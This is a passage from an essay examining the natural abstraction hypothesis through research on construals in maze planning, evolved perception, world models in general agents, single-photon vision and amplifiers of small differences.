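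Wentworth's other reply was to a reader who expected concepts to vary continuously with small changes in a mind's values. He compared concepts to the clusters in a scatter of points. Different methods might find all six clusters, or merge them into three or two, but they wouldn't produce a continuum of groupings in between. The recommendation system behaves similarly. As the penalty on processing information changes, the system stays at one level of detail for a while and then jumps to another. But Genewein and colleagues stress that these levels come from the payoffs, not from any similarity between the items that is independent of utility. So concepts could be discrete, as Wentworth says, even if the set of available concepts depends on what a mind values.

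### What people notice in a maze

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) tested whether people ignore information in a similar way to an ideal agent.

Their theory is that people planning a route first choose a simplified version of the problem, which the paper calls a construal. In a maze, a construal c is a set of obstacles to take into account, and the planner ignores the rest. Its value is

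VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where π_c is the best plan for the simplified maze, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the set. An obstacle is worth including only if ignoring it would make the plan worse by more than the cost of thinking about it. With seven obstacles there are 128 possible construals. The researchers calculated the value of each one and used the results to predict how likely people were to attend to each obstacle.

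In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes, each an 11-by-11 grid with seven obstacles and a fixed cross of walls. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by 0.133 for each standard-deviation increase in the theory's prediction. The effect was 0.115 in a second group of 162 people, who had to plan in advance because the obstacles vanished after their first move.

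People naturally notice things they pass, so the researchers built four more mazes containing "critical" obstacles, which affected the choice of route but lay far from the best path. After each maze, half of the 156 participants saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been there. A rise of one standard deviation in the theory's prediction nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer. In two further experiments, 167 and 179 people had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them while planning. They were more likely to inspect the obstacles that the theory predicted, and they looked at them for longer. The five groups included 825 people in total.

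Two control groups helped to rule out simpler explanations. One group looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, but only to spot a red dot. The other followed a trail of crumbs along a planner's route, and so made the same moves without planning them. The theory still predicted the planners' answers after Ho and colleagues accounted for what both groups remembered.

In the first experiment, the distance between an obstacle and the path a person took was a better predictor than the theory. Leaving that distance out of the statistical model worsened a standard measure of fit by 1,080 points, against 499 for leaving out the theory's prediction. The order reversed in the critical mazes, which the researchers had designed to separate the two. For correct recall in those mazes, leaving out the distance worsened the fit by 6 points, against 112 for leaving out the theory's prediction.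 Nearness and usefulness to the plan therefore both affect what people notice, and usefulness has an effect that nearness doesn't explain.

These experiments are good evidence for temporary representations that depend on decisions. In the memory experiments, every obstacle was in plain view, so differences in the information that reached people can't explain why they remembered some obstacles and forgot others. The control group that watched for the red dot is the study's closest match to the two-goal box, because it saw the same scene with a different purpose.

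The evidence is much weaker for lasting concepts. Each construal had to last for only one maze, and participants didn't have to learn new categories because they already knew what walls, obstacles and goals were. The theory takes the list of obstacles as given and predicts which ones people will select. That fits Wentworth's view that values only affect which of the available abstractions a mind uses. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find or learn good construals.

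Repeated decisions could plausibly turn a temporary grouping into a permanent one. *The Value of Abstraction*, a review of research on reinforcement learning, suggests that the benefits of abstraction for learning and planning can help explain the pressures that shape representations in people and other organisms. Testing this with mazes would take a different experiment, in which people solve many mazes where only one type of obstacle ever affects the route, then sort unfamiliar obstacles with no maze to solve. If they sorted the obstacles by the feature that used to matter, they would have a concept that their decisions had shaped.

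## Whether having many goals restores shared concepts

The agents with the locked box had one or two decisions to make, whereas people have thousands and keep changing what they want. Someone may need to open a box today, stand on it tomorrow and burn it by the weekend. If every goal needs its own way of grouping boxes, it may be easier to learn what boxes are like and work out each grouping when it is needed. An agent with enough goals would then have to learn about the world rather than any one task, and because agents share a world, their concepts would agree after all.

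Wentworth gave a version of this reply in the discussion of his 2021 essay on testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. A reader had suggested a link to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same intermediate things, such as money or safety. Wentworth agreed, saying that natural abstractions are the information relevant to many things in many places, and are therefore most likely to matter to any particular agent.

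If an agent cares about one place picked at random from a hundred, information that reaches all hundred will reach that one, while a detail that affects only one place has a 1 per cent chance of mattering. But the choice isn't random for animals, which care a great deal about their own mouths, skin and young, and the details that affect those places are often close at hand.

### Navigators and landowners

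Kaj Sotala, who had pursued a similar idea, argued in the same discussion that concepts are quite task-specific. Two people in the same surroundings will develop different concepts if they have different jobs or even different tools.

One of his examples was navigation. Modern sailors use charts that show the sea from above. Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia, whom Sotala called Polynesian, imagine a third island, besides the ones they are sailing between, and track its position relative to the stars during the voyage. Western anthropologists found this very hard to understand. Some thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies, although it may not exist. The navigators found the charts just as hard to understand.

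Sotala's other example was the law of airspace. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land. After the aeroplane was invented, the law changed so that they couldn't forbid flights overhead. Sotala took this to mean that the concept of owning land had existed to serve certain purposes, and that people redefined it when it got in the way of another one, fast travel.

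He also proposed a mechanism in which evolution gives organisms rewards for behaviour that used to help them reproduce, and the organisms form concepts that group situations by how they lead to those rewards. A child finds "adult" a natural concept because adults can help or hinder the child much more than other children can. These concepts are close to decision-relevant abstractions for rewards set by evolution.

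Wentworth answered that values affect which abstractions a mind picks from a discrete set, but not what is in the set. He saw the airspace case as a problem with definitions. The law had defined ownership by a boundary in space, and such boundaries rarely match the concept behind them. When aeroplanes exposed the mismatch, people corrected the definition and kept the concept.

That reading of the airspace case is plausible but hard to test, because almost any change in a concept could be described as a repair to its definition. Evidence from before the change would help. If people in 1850 already thought it silly to sue a balloonist for trespass, Wentworth is probably right about this case.

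His reply didn't take up the navigators, who are a harder case for him. Suppose a boat sails a straight course and the reference island lies 30 miles off to one side. Let θ be the angle between the direction of the island and a line at right angles to the course. The distance x that the boat still has to sail before it draws level with the island is

x = 30 tan θ

At 45 degrees the boat has 30 miles to go. Anyone who knows the angle can work out the boat's progress along the course, and vice versa. The two traditions therefore carry the same information about how far the boat has come, and they have the same abstraction by any measure in bits, but people trained in one could hardly make sense of the other.

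In *Natural Abstractions*, Lang, Jenner and Chan raise the general problem that information theory ignores how a mind represents its information. Cryptographers can scramble a message in a way that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message still holds all of its information, but nobody can use it. If sharing a concept means being able to translate easily between two minds, showing that both hold the same information doesn't show that they share concepts.

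### Are the available concepts separate?

Wentworth's answer to Sotala depends on the set of abstractions being discrete. His main argument is again that people learn words such as "snow" from very few examples. He acknowledges that some people divide snow into many kinds, but each kind would also be a distinct concept.

The speed of word learning supports the weaker claim that people's concepts are close enough for conversation. Two people can agree about a snowfield and a snowball after one example each and still disagree about slush. People don't normally check whether their concepts match exactly.

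Lang, Jenner and Chan state the claim more cautiously than Wentworth does. They expect some blurring, because slightly different abstractions will suit minds with different values and surroundings. They take the claim to be that this blurring is too slight for one abstraction to blend into the next, but point out that no theorem shows even this.

The mathematics also doesn't show that the set is independent of what a mind values, because someone has to choose the variables first. In one of their examples, two particles are always on the same side of a line's midpoint. If we describe the particles by their positions, we can infer from either position which side the other particle is on. The system therefore contains redundant information, and Wentworth later defined abstractions in terms of such information. We could equally well describe the particles by their centre of mass and separation,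 as physicists often do. Knowing one of those quantities gives us no information about the other, so the redundancy disappears. A mind's goals could easily influence which description it starts from.

Another reader of Wentworth's essay distinguished a "useful" abstraction hypothesis, that useful summaries exist, from a "unique" one, that there is only one good set of them. The sled whose speed depends on a dozen factors is evidence for the first hypothesis but not the second. The reader thought competing schools within a single science were evidence against uniqueness.

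### One frog, two goals

Psychologists have had a similar debate about perception. Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that evolution shaped our senses to guide useful behaviour, not to show us the world as it is. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where two files can appear in the same folder even though the machine stores them in different places.

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2021) support this view with a theorem. They compare two organisms with the same senses. The one using the "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each sensation and chooses the option whose most probable state has the highest payoff. The one using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoff over all the states that could have caused each sensation and chooses the option with the highest average.

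In one example, a frog chooses where to lay its eggs. A cloudy pool has a 40 per cent chance of being ideal, with a payoff of 10. Otherwise it is too fresh or too salty, and the payoff is 0. A clear pool always has a payoff of 6. The Truth frog compares the ideal payoff of 10 with 6, so it picks the cloudy pool and gets 4 on average. The Fitness-only frog compares that average of 4 with 6 and picks the clear pool.

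The result is not very surprising, because an organism that ranks its options by average payoff can't get a lower average than one that ranks them some other way from the same sensations. The Truth frog loses because it ignores its own uncertainty, which many accurate observers don't do. The Fitness-only frog also needs the odds that a cloudy pool is too salty, at least until it has settled on an average payoff for cloudy pools. After that it can forget about salt and remember only that cloudy pools average 4 and clear pools 6, but this works only as long as its goal stays the same.

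Hoffman's group simulated the evolution of perception. Each simulation began with artificial foragers that had random perceptual systems. Foragers that collected more had more offspring, which inherited a mix of their parents' systems with occasional mutations. After many generations, systems that grouped things by payoff had taken over, and accurate ones had nearly died out.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) reports similar simulations with several independent goals. As the number of goals increased, the difference between perception tuned to payoffs and accurate perception disappeared.

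They illustrate the idea with a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water. A frog tuned to egg-laying has no reason to distinguish water that is too fresh from water that is equally too salty. But if the best fly larvae live in fresh water, the same frog will be bad at finding food.

To see how much a second goal achieves, suppose salinity runs from level 1 (fresh) to level 8 (salty). The value of laying eggs is 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 at the eight levels, and the value of feeding falls steadily from 8 at level 1 to 1 at level 8. The frog can reach pools of every level, but it can have only four different sensations, and it picks at random among pools that feel the same.

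| How the frog groups the levels | Payoff from egg-laying | Payoff from feeding |
|---|---|---|
| By value for eggs: {4, 5}, {3, 6}, {2, 7}, {1, 8} | 4 | 4.5 |
| By salinity: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8} | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| By value for both goals: {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7, 8} | 4 | 8 |

The frog that perceives only a pool's value for eggs feeds no better than if it chose pools blindly. Grouping pools by salinity is a good compromise, but the frog in the last row does best at both feeding and laying eggs. Its odd sensations single out the freshest pool and the two best for eggs, so two goals are not enough to force accurate perception.

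If the frog has eight goals, each with a different best salinity level, four sensations can no longer pick out every best pool. A frog that groups pools by salinity misses the best level by half a level on average, while the frog tuned to eggs misses it by two. If payoffs change gradually with salinity, the smaller error reduces the payoff less, so the accurate grouping does better.

Two assumptions separate the opposing results. Prakash and colleagues treat the fitness function as fixed and known to the organism when it chooses, although they acknowledge that it differs between, say, feeding and mating. Berke and colleagues assume several independent functions and a perceptual system that can't change to suit whichever function currently applies. A stick looks the same whether you want to burn it or fight with it. If perception could change completely for each goal, the frog could have one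 set of sensations for eggs and another for food, and accuracy would lose its advantage.

The calculations for eight goals also depended on payoffs changing gradually with salinity. If payoffs varied at random from level to level, neighbouring pools would be no more alike in value than distant ones, and any grouping into four pairs would do equally well on average, however many goals the frog had. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, which also defends Hoffman's view, gives every possible payoff function equal weight. There are 40,320 ways to assign eight different payoffs to eight levels, and only one of them rises steadily with salinity. With enough levels, the share of functions that preserve the order falls to practically zero. The paper argues that the logic of natural selection cannot justify any other weighting. But chemistry seems to justify one, because eggs in slightly saltier water generally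 do about as well as before.

A changing environment may have much the same effect as changing goals. According to Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, an organism in such an environment benefits, up to a point, from picking up apparently useless information, even compared with a rival that uses the same number of bits but doesn't pick up that information.

None of this singles out information that travels far. The frog has to be in or beside the pool to sense the salt.

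### What a general agent has to know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove the strongest formal version of the reply, which is that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" has many meanings. Here it means an estimate of the transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each outcome of an action in a given state.

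A goal in the theorem is a condition to meet now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and a goal can also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent must achieve every goal up to that depth with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, so δ measures how far it may fall short. From the agent's choices alone, an outsider can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

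√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a stiff lock opens on 30 per cent of tries. The agent may either raise its left hand and then aim for the lock to open at most k times in 100 tries, or raise its right hand and then aim for more than k. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. If we repeat the offer with larger values of k, the agent switches from its right hand to its left at about k = 30, so someone who has never tried the lock can estimate the probability from the agent's choices.

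For an event with a probability of 0.3, the error in a perfect agent's modelled probability is at most 0.065 at depth 101. If the agent achieves half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 0.092. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the perfect agent's limit is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the theorem holds even if the agent doesn't know that the event can happen. Rare nearby events, such as a key snapping in a lock, can therefore be missing from the agent's model.

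The conditions are demanding. The environment must have finitely many states, its probabilities must stay the same over time, and the agent must see the full state. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which rules out the original locked box, because the wrong key jams it permanently. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the competence condition. The method still recovered an accurate model from agents that did well on average at very deep goals.

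Having many goals is not enough either, because the goals also have to be long. Richens and colleagues prove that if each of an agent's goals concerns only the next step, even perfect performance on all of them reveals nothing about the probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. But the goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying world. For example, an observer in the next town whose goals all concern the colour it sees never has to learn that locks have notches. Cifuentes also warns that the result may fail if the agent loses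 something by taking longer.

The theorem supports the idea that competent agents share concepts. Two such agents with the same states and actions must hold nearly the same model, since each model is within a known error of the truth. But whoever sets up the problem chooses the states and actions. If the states include the position of the notch, the theorem implies that a general agent has to know what each key does to each kind of lock, but otherwise it implies nothing about the notch. Agents with different bodies also have different actions, as the two climbers did on the stairs. And the model is implicit in the agent's behaviour, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan or divides the world into concepts the way the model does.

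### Fifty tasks

How much close-range detail does an agent with many goals need? Suppose a detail matters to a share q of all tasks, and an agent has k tasks chosen independently. The chance that the detail matters to at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Share of tasks to which the detail matters | 1 task | 10 tasks | 50 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
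| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

An agent with one task can almost certainly ignore a detail that matters to 5 per cent of tasks, but an agent with 50 tasks has a 92 per cent chance of needing it. This probability does not depend on how far away the detail can be observed, so it is the same for the colour of a box, the side its notch is on and the friction of its handle. Having more varied tasks therefore makes an agent keep more details of every kind, including those that cannot be observed from a distance.

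The reply is correct that having a variety of tasks makes agents more alike. If Ann and Ben have one task each and Ann needs to know about notches, the chance that Ben does too is 5 per cent. If they have 50 tasks each, the chance is 92 per cent. This effect may also be why some researchers expect neural networks trained on more tasks to converge. But the concepts Ann and Ben come to share include the notch, which no distant observer could tell them about.

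Wentworth could still argue that information with a wide reach has a larger q. Suppose the colour matters to half of all tasks and the notch to 5 per cent. Over 50 tasks, an agent would use the colour about 25 times and the notch two or three times. If it had room for only one and every use were worth the same, it should keep the colour. But if each use of the colour were worth £1 and each use of the notch £50, the notch would be worth about £125 in total and the colour £25. Distance affects which is worth keeping only through how often the information is useful, and the value of each use can outweigh that.

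The calculation also assumes that each agent draws its tasks independently from the same pool, but real tasks come in bundles. Suppose one person in twenty is a locksmith, and all of a locksmith's tasks, but no one else's, depend on the notch. The notch still matters to 5 per cent of tasks overall, but a person picked at random now has only a 5 per cent chance of needing it, however many tasks they have. In that case, variety within a trade doesn't make different trades' concepts more alike, and Sotala's navigators and chart-readers could each make a thousand voyages without coming to share a concept of where the boat is.

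## Agents as amplifiers of small differences

In most of the examples so far, the loss of close-range detail was a fixed feature of the world that agents had to cope with. Agents also affect how far a detail travels. Someone who reads the notch on the locked box and phones a friend in another town to describe it has sent that detail further than twenty unreliable copies could.

An amplifier is a system in which a small difference reliably produces a specific large one. People, animals and many machines are amplifiers. If amplifiers are common, knowing how noise spreads through air and steel isn't enough to determine which information reaches distant places.

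### Two ways to enlarge a difference

If someone moves one ball in a lottery machine very slightly, a different number will probably win. This is also a small cause with a large effect, but nobody can work out from the winning number where the ball was.

An artificial example shows the difference between effect and information. Suppose someone tosses a thousand coins out of sight, counts the heads, adds one if the notch is on the left, and turns on a lamp if the total is odd. For any given tosses, moving the notch to the other side always switches the lamp, so the notch has the largest possible effect on it. But the number of heads is equally likely to be odd or even, so the lamp is on half the time wherever the notch is. The mutual information between the notch and the lamp is therefore 0 bits.

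Now suppose an electrician wires the lamp directly to the lock, so that it comes on only when the notch is on the left. Moving the notch still switches the lamp every time, but the mutual information is 1 bit, and anyone who can see the lamp knows where the notch is.

The lamp with the coins behaves like a chaotic system. In such a system a small difference δ₀ grows roughly exponentially, as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt)

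where λ sets the speed, until it is about as large as the system allows. Meanwhile it mixes with countless other small differences that the observer doesn't know about, which play the part of the coins. This is how a gas in a sealed box loses its detail. The directly wired lamp is a controlled amplifier.

Which kind a system is depends partly on the observer. Someone who had counted the coins could read the notch from either lamp.

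### From Maxwell's rock to Schrödinger's gene

In *Determinism and Free Will*, an essay he wrote for a Cambridge club in 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell gave examples of tiny causes with enormous results. Frost loosens a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark sets fire to a forest, and a word starts a war. He thought people achieve great things by taking advantage of such moments. His list includes both kinds of amplification. Nobody could work out the last push on a rock from where it came to rest, but an army ordered to attack does roughly what the order specifies.

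Another of Maxwell's images, the pointsman, is purely of the controlled kind. A pointsman is a railway worker who switches trains between lines, and the historian Matthew Stanley traces Maxwell's use of the image in both religious and scientific arguments. In physics, the pointsman became "Maxwell's demon", an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. Pulling the lever takes very little energy compared with the train's, but it determines which town the train reaches, so people on the platform there can tell which way the lever went.

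In the 1930s Pascual Jordan, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, based a theory of life on amplification. By 1936 his interest in biology was drawing him away from quantum physics, according to Howard (2013), in *Quantum Mechanics in Context*. In a stone, the random behaviour of single atoms averages out. Jordan argued that in an organism a few molecules direct all the rest, so an unpredictable quantum event in one of them can change what the whole organism does. As evidence he cited experiments in which a single quantum of radiation seemed enough to kill a bacterium.

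The theory was poorly received. In 1935 the philosopher Edgar Zilsel accused Jordan of using quantum mechanics to rescue vitalism, the doctrine that living things need a principle beyond physics and chemistry. Jordan had also joined the Nazi Party and compared an organism's directing molecules to political leadership, which did not help his case after the war. The physicist Walter Elsasser returned to the subject in *Quantum mechanics, amplifying processes, and living matter*.

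Jordan's theory makes two separate claims, that the small event is random and that the organism reliably amplifies it. *One photon in a sea of darkness* (Vanderleek, 2025) describes a single-photon detector at Leiden University that illustrates the difference. Nobody can predict when the next photon will enter the detector, but each one that does sets off a click that anyone in the room can hear.

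Erwin Schrödinger kept the idea of reliable amplification but thought that quantum randomness had no important role in the orderly processes of life, although it might help to make mutations accidental. In *What Is Life?* (1944), he pointed out that physical laws are usually precise only because they average over huge numbers of atoms. A count of n independent atoms typically varies by about √n, which is 10 per cent for a hundred atoms and 0.1 per cent for a million. A gene has too few atoms to be stable through averaging, yet families pass on the same trait for centuries. Schrödinger proposed that a gene is a solid molecule whose atoms form a fixed, non-repeating pattern containing a code for the organism. Changing a few atoms would then produce one particular inherited change.

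On this account, genes are controlled amplifiers. A difference of a few atoms, too small to detect from across the room, can show in the whole body of an animal and its descendants.

### From a photon to a button

In the rod cells of the eye, biologists have measured nearly every step of the amplification. A single photon of visible light has about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of energy. Gross, Pugh and Burns (2015), in *cGMP in mouse rods*, describe what happens when a rod absorbs one:

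1. The photon activates one molecule of the pigment rhodopsin, which stays active for about 40 milliseconds.
2. During that time the rhodopsin activates molecules of a protein called transducin, at about 350 per second. That makes about 14.
3. Each transducin switches on one molecule of an enzyme. About ten of these are active when the response is at its peak.
4. The enzyme breaks down cGMP, a small molecule that keeps channels in the cell's outer membrane open.
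5. Some channels close. The current through them varies with roughly the cube of the cGMP concentration, so a 10 per cent fall in cGMP reduces the local current by 27 per cent.
6. Less positive charge flows in, the voltage across the membrane changes, and the rod releases less glutamate, the chemical that carries its signal to the next cell.

According to *Pepperberg plot*, a study that models the responses of mouse rods, one photon closes 5 to 10 per cent of a rod's open channels. *Local, nonlinear effects of cGMP and Ca2+ reduce single photon response variability* explains that the number of transducin molecules and the working life of each enzyme vary at random. Even so, the overall response is much the same each time. Feedback helps to control it, because when channels close, calcium falls and the cell makes cGMP faster. Mouse rods without this feedback respond three to four times as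 strongly to a photon and take much longer to recover.

Showing that the person notices is much harder. In the 1940s, Selig Hecht and his colleagues showed people very dim flashes and estimated that vision requires 5 to 7 photons. *Testing the limits of human vision with quantum states of light* (2018) argues that this was probably an overestimate, while *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* gives estimates ranging from a few absorbed photons to several tens. The question is hard to settle with ordinary lamps because the number of photons varies from flash to flash. When flashes average one photon each, about a quarter of them contain two or more.

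Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, solved this problem with a crystal that occasionally turns one photon into a pair. A camera caught one of the pair while the other went towards the participant's eye. Three men in their twenties sat in the dark for over half an hour. In each trial they heard two beeps about 0.8 seconds apart, either of which might come with a photon. They chose the beep they thought had come with one and rated their confidence. The researchers analysed only the 2,420 trials, out of 30,767, in which the camera had registered exactly one photon.

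| Trials | Correct answers | P value |
|---|---|---|
| All single-photon trials | 51.6% | 0.0545 |
| The 242 in which the participant was most confident | 60% | 0.001 |
| Those within ten seconds of an earlier photon | 56% | 0.02 |
| Those with no photon in the previous ten seconds | 51.0% | 0.2 |
| Controls in which the camera registered nothing | 50.5% | 0.08 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this good from guessing alone. Even a perfect observer could not have done much better than the overall accuracy of 51.6 per cent. The photon reached the eye in only about 20 per cent of the selected trials, and the eye turns about 30 per cent of such photons into a signal, which leaves a real signal in 6 per cent of trials. Someone who got all of those right and guessed the rest would score 6 + 94/2 = 53 per cent. At 51.6 per cent accuracy, an answer contains less than a thousandth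 of a bit about which beep came with the photon.

Holmes, Wang and Kwiat (2017), in *Correspondence*, objected that the study had too few trials, used inappropriate statistics and was internally inconsistent. They withdrew the critique in May 2018 after referees pointed out that one of its central estimates was too uncertain, and they called the experiment the best evidence so far for single-photon vision.

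*Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* (Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues, 2024) presents a more serious challenge. If the brain had access to every photon signal, detecting a dim flash in darkness should be easier than telling which of two dim flashes is brighter. All five human participants showed the opposite pattern, as did one type of cell in the primate retina. The researchers infer that this cell type receives a signal only when at least two photons arrive close together in time within a pool of about 2,000 rods. They also report that they repeated the single-photon experiment almost exactly, with more trials, and got chance performance, but they had not yet published those results.

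*Introduction to Quantum Ophthalmology* (2026), a review, still presents single-photon vision as demonstrated, which seems too strong. Rods almost certainly amplify single photons, but the evidence that people can report them comes from only three men, and the overall result was marginal. The Leiden group was testing this ability again in 2025, and its leader told Vanderleek that he didn't know how the experiment would turn out.

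Discarding single-photon signals can help a retina avoid false alarms, because rhodopsin occasionally activates without light. Suppose one pool of rods produces an average of 0.1 false signals in the time it takes to see a flash. A retina that passed on every signal would raise a false alarm 9.5 per cent of the time. Requiring at least two signals would cut that rate to 0.5 per cent. The retina would then miss many real photons but still detect a flash strong enough to produce several signals. An animal's eye therefore has to amplify some differences and suppress others. Which ones it should suppress depends on how common the noise is and how much each kind of mistake harms the animal, rather than on the photon itself.

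### The notch at step twenty

In the original example of the locked box, the colour travelled outward perfectly while the notch faded to 0.0001 bits after twenty steps. Now add an agent who stands at the box and opens the door of the building if the notch is on the left (call this 1) but leaves it shut if the notch is on the right (0). Suppose that each step copies the position of the door, like the colour, without error. If N is the notch and D₂₀ the twentieth copy of the door's position, then

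I(N; D₂₀) = 1 bit

The twentieth copy of the notch is still useless, but anyone who sees the twentieth copy of the door's position and knows the agent's rule can tell where the notch is.

This doesn't contradict the Telephone Theorem, because the agent reads the notch before any information is lost. An amplifier can't restore lost information, so an agent five steps away can send on only the 0.08 bits that remain there.

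| What the agent does | Information about the notch at step 20 | Information about the original colour at step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0001 bits | 1 bit |
| Opens the door if the notch is on the left | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same, but misreads one notch in ten | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| The same, but reads the notch from five steps away | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |
| Opens the door if the box has an ultraviolet stamp | 0.0001 bits | 1 bit |
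| Paints every box red before anyone copies its colour | 0.0001 bits | 0 bits |

The box and the noise are the same in every row. In the last row, the agent has removed the one fact that used to reach everybody.

An agent that reads a detail transmits it to distant observers only if the agent's visible behaviour varies with that detail. The delivery of medicine to the distant town did not vary with the detail the agent had read.

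Nobody can therefore list the information that reaches distant places without first describing the agents along the way. A complete physical description of the world would include these agents, because they are physical objects. But the argument from distance can't rely on such a description, because it would also include what the agents notice and how they sort it, which the argument was supposed to explain.

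### Thompson's evolved circuit

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a process like natural selection to design an electronic circuit for telling a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The circuit had to work without a clock, the regular pulse that normally keeps the parts of a digital circuit in step. A program tried random arrangements on a real chip whose cells could be rewired by software, kept those that did best, and combined and mutated them to make the next generation.

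After several thousand generations the circuit did this almost perfectly, but its wiring diagram did not show how. Some cells had no path to the output, yet the circuit did worse when Thompson fixed their values. The same arrangement worked less well in a different part of the chip or at a different temperature. The circuit evidently relied on physical properties of that particular piece of silicon, which the digital description leaves out.

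Engineers normally describe a chip as a network of ones and zeros because they design it to behave like one. Each logic gate takes a voltage that is roughly high or roughly low and puts out one that is clearly high or clearly low, so small errors disappear at every stage. Controlled amplifiers therefore create the digital abstraction. Thompson's program selected arrangements only for the right output, whether or not they preserved that abstraction, and it found some in which other small differences affected the result.

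One reader of Wentworth's 2021 essay on testing the natural abstraction hypothesis similarly predicted that a circuit evolved in a detailed simulation would exploit the unusual conditions in which V = IR fails. Wentworth replied that once we understand abstraction well, it should be straightforward to recognise when a system violates an abstraction, because an abstraction is basically a checkable constraint. He is probably right that an engineer with the right instruments could discover that Thompson's chip is not behaving digitally. But that discovery wouldn't provide the new description, which depends on what the selection process rewarded and on the chip it used.

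### Small actions with large effects

Agents like the one at the door would matter little if they were rare. In an online discussion about how much control an agent can exert, one commenter argued that most changes stay local. The immune system may stop a cancerous cell before it affects the person, and a new mayor makes little difference to the neighbouring cities. This supports Wentworth's view because it suggests that amplification is rare.

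However, the same commenter explained why ambitious agents look for exceptions. An agent can send only a limited amount of information into the world at each moment, so to change a very large environment it has to start a process that grows by itself. An agent that optimises at a distance in Wentworth's sense will often need to do this.

Snowballing makes the effect bigger, but it doesn't give the agent more options. A pointsman with one lever chooses between two towns whether the train has ten passengers or a thousand. The commenter adds that plans that rely on snowballing take time and are brittle. If a plan depends on twenty predictions and each is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all twenty are right only about 12 per cent of the time. The agent can instead widen the channel by gathering more resources, which lets it respond when something unexpected happens.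 An agent that can't do so has good reason to prefer controlled amplifiers, such as switches, seeds and written orders.

Another reader of the 2021 essay concluded more generally that abstraction needs a different account where there are agents. In a gas, information survives through averages over huge numbers of similar parts. Agency involves what the reader called "conspiracies", in which many different parts, such as a lock, a key, a locksmith and a door, work together towards one result. Averaging over these parts would not show why the door is open.

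### Whether Wentworth's answer is circular

Wentworth had already accepted part of this when a reader suggested that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural if sufficiently influential agents use it, because other minds then need it to predict distant events. Wentworth added that the same can happen without agents. If the Earth were destroyed and only one tree survived, much of its DNA sequence wouldn't help predict anything far away, so the sequence wouldn't be a natural abstraction. But "tree-like DNA sequence" can be one as long as there are many genetically similar trees.

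The tree example depends on amplification more than it seems to. There are many similar trees because trees copy their DNA and grow according to it, as Schrödinger's account of the gene leads us to expect. A tree isn't an agent in any rich sense, but it is a controlled amplifier, and a change in one ancestor's DNA can spread through a whole forest.

The answer does work for newcomers. A child who grows up in a town where people open doors according to notches has to learn about notches to predict what the neighbours will do, and so does any other mind that arrives there. Money is a more familiar example. The difference between a real banknote and a good forgery may be tiny, but banks and shops react to it in ways that affect people far away. As a process in time, this isn't circular, because one generation's concepts affect the world in which the next generation learns.

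It does become circular if we use it to explain why agents have these concepts rather than others. Let C be the set of features that influential agents act on, and R(C) the set that reaches distant places when they do. The argument from distance, with Wentworth's addition, implies that the two sets should match:

C = R(C)

Suppose the colour reaches everyone whatever agents do, while the notch and the stamp reach distant places only if agents visibly act on them. Then {colour}, {colour, notch}, {colour, stamp} and {colour, notch, stamp} all satisfy the equation. With ten close-range features there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, solutions. The equation requires agents to notice the colour but doesn't determine which other features they notice. Two towns with identical boxes could settle on different solutions, and each town's concepts would count as natural there.

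Wentworth could restrict the original argument to the features that appear in every solution, where it still works. These features reach distant places regardless of what agents notice. The energy of a sealed gas is a good candidate, but the notch is not one of them.

Before anyone opened a door because of the notch, almost no information about it reached distant places, so the first person to act on it must have learned about it at close range. Even afterwards, people far away can predict a great deal from seeing the open door without ever learning that the lock has a notch. The person at the box still has to find the notch by looking or by touch.

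## A different summary for each distance

The person who feels for the notch and the observer in the next town are both at a finite distance from the lock, but the Telephone Theorem describes only the limit of infinite distance. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lang, Jenner and Chan object that most interesting concepts apply at distances well short of that limit. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away. In another galaxy, noise has erased any information about it, and by the heat death of the universe it certainly doesn't matter. Taken literally, the theorem implies that even the gear's speed is not a natural abstraction.

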